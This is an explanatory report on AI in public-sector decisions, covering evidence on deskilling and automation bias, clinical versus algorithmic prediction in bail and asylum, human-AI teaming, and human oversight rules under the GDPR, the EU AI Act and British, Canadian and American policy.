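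Other evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the system was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. However, the experience doctors gained over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

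Budzyń and his co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating when they answered letters about it. Still, according to ThePrint, 77 per cent of physicians in a 2026 survey of American healthcare workers feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but a survey of fears can't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

### People who never learned without it

Newcomers may be more at risk than experts because they have no earlier habits to return to. The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, but it was not designed to test this. All seven had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and there was no comparison group learning without AI. They would probably have improved over nearly two years anyway, so they may have learned less than they should have even though they got no worse. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations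 after the AI was removed.

By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI detection improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. This is plausible, because beginners learn what polyps look like when the software draws a box around them. But it was a retrospective study of six doctors in Poland, only some of whom had trained with AI, so one unusually talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

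The evidence from other kinds of work is less encouraging. ThePrint describes a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic in which people who fully delegated software tasks to AI worked faster but learned the skill less well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

These results need not conflict with the Polish trainees' improvement. The trainees still move the camera, look at the bowel and decide whether a marked spot is a polyp, whereas a student who copies a chatbot's solution may skip all the work she would have learned from. A new benefits officer could use a program in either way. If it flagged a sudden rise in a household's income and she had to find out why, she might soon learn that a final holiday payment can cause one. She would learn much less from signing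 letters that gave the program's decision.

### Less effort, with the skill intact

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The researchers ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

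In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot, although about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which held even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. An official who is less willing to say "I don't know" may sign a letter they would otherwise have held back.

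The 80 per cent figure overstates how much reasoning the chatbot displaced, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer on their own. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers reduced correct answers by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it did harm only when people consulted it, they lost about 27 correct answers for every 100 consultations. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. Someone used to chatbots that solve such puzzles easily had some reason to trust this one.

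The later experiments are good evidence that people had not lost the ability to solve the puzzles. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle, chosen at random. In the groups with no time limit or reward, people solved that puzzle 46.9 per cent of the time in the second experiment and 42.4 per cent in the third, close to the 45.8 per cent for people who never had a chatbot. When Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told people after each one whether they were right, success on the puzzle without the chatbot rose to 64.2 per cent. People also rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more often, 42.3 per cent of the time instead of 20.0 per cent.

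People could therefore think harder than they normally did, though even with money at stake they accepted most of the wrong answers they were given. The experiments each lasted only one session, so they cannot show whether someone who accepts answers this way every day for five years eventually loses the ability to do better.

In a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, knowledge workers (people who mainly work with information) reported making less cognitive effort when they used generative AI. People may report less effort because they have stopped checking the output or because they have less left to do. An officer who no longer adds up payslips by hand also makes less effort, but that would not count as a decline in her judgement unless she also stopped asking whether the payslips were the right ones.

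### What British officials describe

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on AI in British public services, including policymakers, practitioners and people from charities. The interviews took place between June and August 2025 and focused particularly on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities.

Participants thought that public servants tended to trust AI output too much and reflect on it too little. One repeated claims about research on AI "eating into critical thinking skills and decreasing grey matter", but did not describe any colleagues whose thinking had got worse.

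Another participant described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different" from what the assessment had found, and the social worker noticed. If she had not, the participant said, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. The story is second-hand and gives few details, but it shows how a generated summary could have affected someone's care. It is poor evidence of weakened judgement, since the social worker caught the error. However, she had presumably also seen the assessment, and a manager who saw only the summary would have been much less likely to notice.

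The interviews provide more evidence on whether councils can check what their staff and suppliers are doing. One participant cited official figures showing that 2 per cent of the local public-sector workforce had a background in digital data or technology, compared with 6 per cent of the public sector as a whole. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they wanted a product changed. Staff often taught themselves to use AI, sometimes secretly, and one council's policy on using it was "buried somewhere" and full of jargon.

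These are signs of weak capacity rather than decline, since a council that never employed many data specialists has not lost them. But they would make a decline hard to detect, because a council that does not count mistakes cannot tell whether its staff are catching fewer of them. Lyu and colleagues found that councils had no shared way to measure AI's benefits or harms, and that error rates and how much work staff had to redo rarely came up in their discussions.

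One participant said parents' biggest fear was that their children's plans would "start looking the same". The law requires a plan to fit the individual child. An experienced caseworker who has written many plans from scratch may see at once that a generated plan could describe any child with autism. A colleague who has only edited generated drafts may come to think that plans are supposed to read like that. This is a reasonable worry about newcomers, but the interviews did not test it.

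Neither these interviews nor the study of Allegheny County's hotline measured the same officials' unaided judgement before and after they started using a program. An office could do this by giving its staff similar old files each year, with the program's answer removed, and comparing their decisions with those upheld on appeal. It would need to include staff who later left, because those who stay may be the ones who like working with the program or who were always good at catching its mistakes.

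### Handing work to tools

Defenders of automation reply that people have always given up skills when tools made them unnecessary. Few officials today could copy a ledger in neat handwriting, for example, and no claimant is worse off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, critics of the deskilling interpretation proposed the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who doesn't have to search every frame for polyps can pay more attention to reaching hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the polyps she finds. They thought this became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, faulty or misleading.

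The letter compares AI with calculators and autopilot, but Budzyń and his co-authors replied by citing research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Autopilot may still be well worth having, but airlines cannot assume that a pilot who rarely flies by hand will do it well in an emergency.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* argues that generative AI differs from calculators, spreadsheets and search engines. Those tools saved a great deal of time without the loss of knowledge the paper reports for AI, because students still had to work out how to solve the problem. An official using a calculator has to decide for herself to divide annual pay by 26, and may notice that this makes no sense for someone who worked half the year. If she asks a chatbot whether the claimant owes money, it can choose the method for her. But the difference depends on how she uses the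 tool. She can ask a chatbot to do just one calculation, and Robodebt showed that an office can stop reasoning for itself even when the computer only does simple division.

It is safer to give up a skill if nobody will need it to check the tool. Staff don't need neat handwriting to find errors in a benefit calculation, but it helps to know how the calculation works. An office can safely let most staff forget how it works if a few people still know and have enough time to investigate when something looks wrong.

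People can also learn to do difficult work by doing routine work. An officer who has handled hundreds of ordinary late claims has a sense of what a normal excuse looks like, and may therefore notice a strange one. If the program takes all the ordinary claims, her successor will see only strange ones and have nothing to compare them with. The successor will have more time for harder cases but be less prepared to judge them.

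The officer also has to keep the time that the program saves. Suppose she used to spend six minutes on each of her 40 letters, or four hours in total, and the program cuts this to two minutes each. She gains two hours and 40 minutes, enough to spend 40 minutes on each of four difficult households. If her manager responds by giving her 120 letters, she is back to four hours, and the difficult households get two minutes each like everyone else.

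## Is an official's judgement better than the computer's?

If officials who rely on computers lose some of their judgement, the loss to the public depends on how good that judgement was. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace attempts to measure this back to a study of 3,000 parolees that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of earlier offences, were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also made no prediction in many cases, while the count gave one for every prisoner.

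### Experts against formulas

Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a person weighs the facts in her head, and mechanical when a fixed procedure combines them. Those facts can include an expert's ratings, even when the procedure is mechanical. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two methods in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The mechanical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them, once one of the studies was later corrected.

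His book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. William Grove later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, including diagnoses, success in training and parole violations. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly better in eight. A difference counted as clear if it was roughly as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent right. The experts usually had all the facts used in the formula plus others, and they never had fewer. Experience and training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula.

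Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* in 2000. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that an official needs to meet people to judge them well.

Interviews may still be useful for gathering information. Earlier reviews, as Kuncel (2013) summarises them, suggest that people collect information effectively but are less good at combining it into a decision. If so, the benefits officer is better at phoning a hospital ward to check a date than at weighing that date against six other facts.

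Grove and Meehl counted the 64 ties in the formula's favour, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl had once estimated that deciding by case conference in the American veterans' health service cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But when the two tie, the office loses no accuracy by leaving the decision to a person, so in nearly half of the studies other considerations could reasonably determine which to use.

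### Two judges in one courthouse

A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, but people often don't. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American asylum decisions. Colombians who applied in Miami had an 88 per cent chance of winning before one immigration judge and a 5 per cent chance before another in the same building. If those two judges had decided the same 100 cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83. One of them would have been wrong each time they disagreed, so at least one judge would have been wrong in 42 or more cases. Their actual cases may have differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

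The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards the removal of this kind of inconsistency as one of the main attractions of algorithms. In *Noise* (2021), he and his co-authors Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and "bias" for the average error. They measure total error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which gives

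average squared error = bias² + noise².

If officers set household debts £20 too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of £60, their average squared error is 400 + 3,600 = 4,000. A formula that set every debt exactly £50 too high would have an average squared error of 2,500. By this measure the formula is more accurate, although its bias is two and a half times as large.

The households might disagree, because all of them would be overcharged and the government would collect far more money it was not owed. Squaring the errors also gives one £100 mistake the same weight as four £50 mistakes, which is a choice about whose losses matter most. Sunstein's argument is still strong where officials are as inconsistent as the Miami judges, but it does not justify using a consistently wrong formula such as Robodebt's.

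### Bail and the people nobody released

A bail judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In much of the United States, the decision depends heavily on a prediction of whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Courts make millions of these decisions and usually know within months how they turned out, which makes bail a good way to compare judges with algorithms.

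A person in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges may also have jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the court's database. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggest, and an algorithm tested only on released people would look better than it is.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency. In a simplified version of their method, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two groups should be similar. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is known, and use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest to jail as well. That leaves 80 released,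 the same number as under the strict judge. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did.

Their data came mainly from New York City, and they found similar results in a national dataset. According to Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*, the algorithm could have cut the jail population by 40 per cent without increasing crime, and also reduced the disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The 40 per cent figure depends on a further assumption about the people every judge jailed, because the method can only test the algorithm on people whom some judge released. It also comes from a simulation, and real judges often depart from an algorithm's advice.

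Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers looked at all the defendants whose scores fell below a given cutoff. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of them and 12 per cent of those released misbehave, while another releases 90 per cent and 13 per cent misbehave. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 per cent, the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff. A judge who releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm but has a misconduct rate of 16 per cent is worse at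 telling risky defendants from safe ones. The estimate depends on this extrapolation being right. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from none to 98 per cent.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with an algorithm releasing the same number of people. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

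The weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The researchers built a statistical model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The model did better than the weaker judges, presumably because it left out whatever made them inconsistent.

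The judges did badly in this study, but they were hardly exercising judgement at its best. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. The study is good evidence about officials who decide quickly from a file, such as the benefits officer with forty letters, but much weaker evidence about officials who have time to ask questions and check the answers.

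### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl himself provided the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A formula gives Professor X an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep relying on the formula's prediction. Formulas leave out facts like this because each one is rare, but there are so many kinds of rare fact that together they may affect quite a few cases.

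Grove and Meehl used simple arithmetic to argue against letting officials override the computer whenever a case seems special. When an expert and a formula disagree about a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 200 cases and the expert is right about 120 of them, she makes 40 more correct predictions than the formula. Experts hardly ever make more correct predictions than formulas, so they can't usually be right in most of the cases where the two disagree.

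Grove and Meehl noticed a gap in this argument. An expert may disagree with a formula because she has spotted a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg, or just because she weighs the same facts differently from one day to the next. Many careless disagreements could hide a few excellent overrides. Telling experts to stop making deliberate overrides might then make their predictions worse, since the careless disagreements would remain. Grove and Meehl suggested teaching experts to override only when the case for it is very clear, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question.

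Unlike most special circumstances, a broken leg is also easy to verify and has an obvious effect on a person's plans. The death certificate in the widow's file is equally useful, because it reliably shows that her husband has died and so can't be earning wages. An officer's feeling that a claimant "doesn't seem the type" to commit fraud is neither a reliable fact nor a reliable guide to what the claimant did.

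About 10 per cent of the judges in the bail study beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and their decisions were fairer too. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the better ones and let only them override the algorithm. The better judges also had much the same experience and political affiliations as the others. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

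### What an accurate prediction leaves out

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that governments too readily treat an accurate prediction as a good decision. They object, among other things, that an official can't tell from a prediction alone what to do. A score may correctly identify a defendant who will probably miss her court date. Jailing her would prevent that, but a reminder might too, and it would cost much less. When Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) tested text-message reminders on New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences, missed court dates fell by about a fifth.

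They also object that the data often record a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Bail algorithms predict arrests, because courts have no record of crimes that the police never discovered. If the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour. An algorithm can predict those arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who is dangerous.

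Defenders of formulas can reasonably answer that an official who ignores the score must also guess which action will work, and she may rely on an even worse stand-in without writing it down. When therapists said they wanted to change behaviour rather than predict it, Grove and Meehl similarly replied that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. Officials can't avoid prediction, but they still may not have the right one. To find out whether reminders work better than jail, a government has to try both.

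A person may also be entitled to a hearing whether or not it makes the decision more accurate. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court considered the cases of prisoners whom the board had refused an oral hearing. Lord Reed wrote that a hearing both helps the board decide and reflects the prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in a decision so important to him. The board therefore could not refuse a hearing merely because the prisoner was unlikely to be released.

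This argument holds even if interviews make predictions worse, but it doesn't follow that the person who listens must make the final prediction. An official could hear the prisoner, correct errors in his file and then let a formula combine the facts. The prisoner might well prefer a formula that frees him to a board that listens to him and keeps him in prison. He would have a fair complaint, though, if nothing he said could change the result. Wang and colleagues add that giving people a real chance to contest a score takes staff and time, which reduces the savings that made the algorithm attractive.

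### Chatbots on the bench

Most of these comparisons used simple formulas or statistical models. Language models can read the arguments in a case, so researchers have begun to compare them with judges on questions of law, where the comparison doesn't require waiting for an outcome.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, with four versions that varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges responded to sympathy but not noticeably to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

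On the usual view of an appeal court's job, the model did better, because a defendant's likeability doesn't affect whether he is guilty under the law. But experienced judges may use sympathy as a sign that a rule is about to produce a bad result, much as an official might hesitate over a late claim from a hospital patient. A *Washington Post* column, reproduced in part in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing. The law students who took the same test behaved like GPT-4o, which could mean that they were more faithful to the law than the judges or that they had not yet learned when to depart from it.

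The experiment can't show whether an official's judgement is better than the computer's, because it measured which facts changed a decision and had no independent answer to compare the decisions with. It was also small, with 31 judges split among four versions, or about eight for each, so one judge's vote could shift a result by 12 percentage points.

In a 2026 follow-up, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more technical problem, about which state's law governed a claim after a car accident. This time the law had a correct answer, and GPT-5 found it in every version of the problem, whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. Federal judges who had taken the same test made mistakes, which are hard to see as good judgement when there was a correct answer. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner still doubted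 that machines would replace human judges any time soon.

Newer models have overtaken both of these. They may be more formalist, or less so if their developers have trained them to give fairness more weight. Either way, an official's willingness to bend a rule is a virtue only where the law allows it.

These tests also supplied the facts, whereas officials often have to find them. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) made a broader comparison, covering 44 occupations, including compliance officers and social workers. Professionals compared finished work by models and by experienced workers without knowing which was which. At first they rated the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of the tasks, and OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for a model it released that December. However, OpenAI was testing its own kind of product, and the test measures whether an expert likes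 a document. An expert can like a care plan without knowing that it lacks something the family never mentioned.

### Do people and programs do better together?

Many governments hope to avoid choosing between the two by giving officials the computer's output and letting them decide. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

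The results depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task can apparently tell when to trust the AI, but people who are bad at it often reject good advice. This fits the formula for review, in which an officer who reduced errors with a poor program can start adding them when the office buys a better one.

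Combinations of people and computers did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and most of the experiments predate today's language models. Officials who draft guidance with a chatbot may gain more than those who use one to check eligibility, but there are too few results to rely on heavily.

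Research on professionals is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had background information on the patient. They also cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. However, doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply to them.

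Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge, who could point to it if the defendant reoffended.

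Elections seem to push judges the other way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A defendant could therefore be jailed just before an election when she would have been released soon after it, with little benefit to public safety.

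An office can get more from combining officials with a program by dividing the cases between them. The program could decide the cases where it is reliable, and officials could take those where they know something that isn't in its data. The office could also design the program's advice around how people use it. In one set of experiments, the best-performing advice was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure, and it led to better decisions than either the people or the algorithm made alone. Both approaches require the office to know which cases its staff judge well, and few offices have measured this.

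### Where the outcome is known and where the aim is in dispute

Bail decisions suit a formula unusually well. The law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gives judges one aim, courts record what happens, and similar cases come up thousands of times. Where a decision has all these features, the evidence favours starting from the formula and overriding it only when the official knows a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

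Choosing which benefit claims to check for fraud is similar, but an office can deal with the missing outcomes more easily than a court can. It can investigate some claims at random, whereas a judge can't release people at random to see what they do. Working out housing benefit involves no prediction. The program will do the sums better than the officer, who contributes by noticing when a fact is wrong.

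Asylum cases also repeat, but nobody reliably learns what happened to the people a judge refused, or what would have happened to those she accepted if she had sent them home. A program trained on past decisions would decide roughly as the average Miami judge does. Colombians' chances of asylum would no longer range from 5 to 88 per cent depending on the judge, which is a real gain, but no accuracy score could show that the average was right. The problem is worse with humanities grants, because experts disagree about what makes a project valuable even after it is finished.

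People often disagree about the aim of a policy decision. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so they never had to say how many defendants a city ought to release. If a city releases more, more people will miss court and fewer will lose their jobs while in jail. A good model might estimate both numbers better than any official. But if a mayor accepts ten more missed court dates to keep one person out of jail, voters may disagree with her, but no record of outcomes can show that she was wrong.

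## Do human oversight rules work, and what works better?

Lawmakers want a person to keep control of the computer, partly because people disagree about aims. They usually require human oversight, but the rules differ in what the reviewer must be able to do and in who checks that she can do it.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The article does not specify how much a reviewer has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidance from European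 data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result. These authorities and the courts check this, often only after someone complains.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ had nobody to ask for the rest, because the lender generally would not have the information and SCHUFA, which did, had not made the decision.

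The court closed this gap by ruling that a score can itself count as the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating such a score is therefore forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the same reasoning ought to cover a benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score. The court did not say what percentage counts as nearly always. The hotline workers in Allegheny County departed from their tool far too often for the reasoning to apply to them, but it is unclear how a court would treat an office that followed its scores 85 per cent of the time. A government can also pass a law authorising the automated decision, provided the law at least lets people obtain human intervention, give their point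 of view and challenge the result.

Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still stand, but the article may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected that the European Commission's proposed reform would make it weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own.

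#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems as well as their use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the office using the system to assign this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

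A human overseer does not have to review every case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and steps in when necessary. On its reading, Article 22 seems to require a person in the loop, while Article 14 requires only a person on the loop, though that person may protect people better. Someone who looked at a whole month's housing benefit reductions might notice that 30 households with a recent death had all had a "pay rise", which an officer signing the letters one at a time would probably miss.

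The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets essential public benefits. But the Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes programs that merely carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's division by 26. It would not cover most grants to organisations either, because the entry on benefits concerns individuals.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. Article 22 and ordinary administrative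 law already bind governments, so *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* goes too far in their case when it argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. Once the duties apply, most developers of systems on the high-risk list will assess their own compliance, and national authorities will be able to inspect them.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. In *Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), a cockpit experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people trained about automation bias took fewer wrong actions on the computer's advice, but missed just as many events when it raised no alarm. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act puts the duty to raise it mainly on the developer, although working conditions also cause the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but can't control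 how many letters the officer gets.

#### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define that phrase, though it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers add detail. The data protection regulator enforces these rules. An officer who signs forty letters without reading them is hardly involved in a meaningful way, so each household that receives one should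 have the rights that go with an automated decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale and publish the assessment before using the system. Under the 2021 version, "the final decision must be made by a human" at the two highest levels. The department's own rating therefore largely determines how much human involvement a system needs, although experts must review the systems with more impact.

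In April 2025, in the same week as the humanities grant terminations, the White House budget office issued guidance on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply. They must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, ensure suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements but must report the waiver to the budget office. Several states are writing rules too. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) mentions Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, whose measures include lists of the systems in use, impact assessments and human review requirements.

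None of these laws and directives specifies what share of wrong outputs a reviewer should catch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains that this is difficult because nobody has established how safe is safe enough, and because a reviewer's performance depends on the system, the person and the circumstances. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended the training, but would find it much harder to fail an office for never using the button.

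### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed officials' discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green thought they all depended on the assumption that people can reliably catch a computer's mistakes, which most of the evidence contradicted.

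An office can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone to sign them. Letting officials override the program does not help if they do so in the wrong cases. Under the policies calling for meaningful input, reviewers were generally supposed to have authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green replied that many officials already have the authority and use it badly, that explanations of the output often make them trust it more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. It is also odd to ask staff to check the predictions of a program that the office bought because it predicts better than they do.

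Green also argued that oversight rules do harm because the promise of a human reviewer makes a poor system look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a score of the defendant's risk of reoffending in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that there is no reason to use a score that must never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court has to ask whether it is good enough to do so.

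Detroit police arrested a man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green had good reason to hold the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it, though even a tool that unreliable might produce leads for detectives to investigate.

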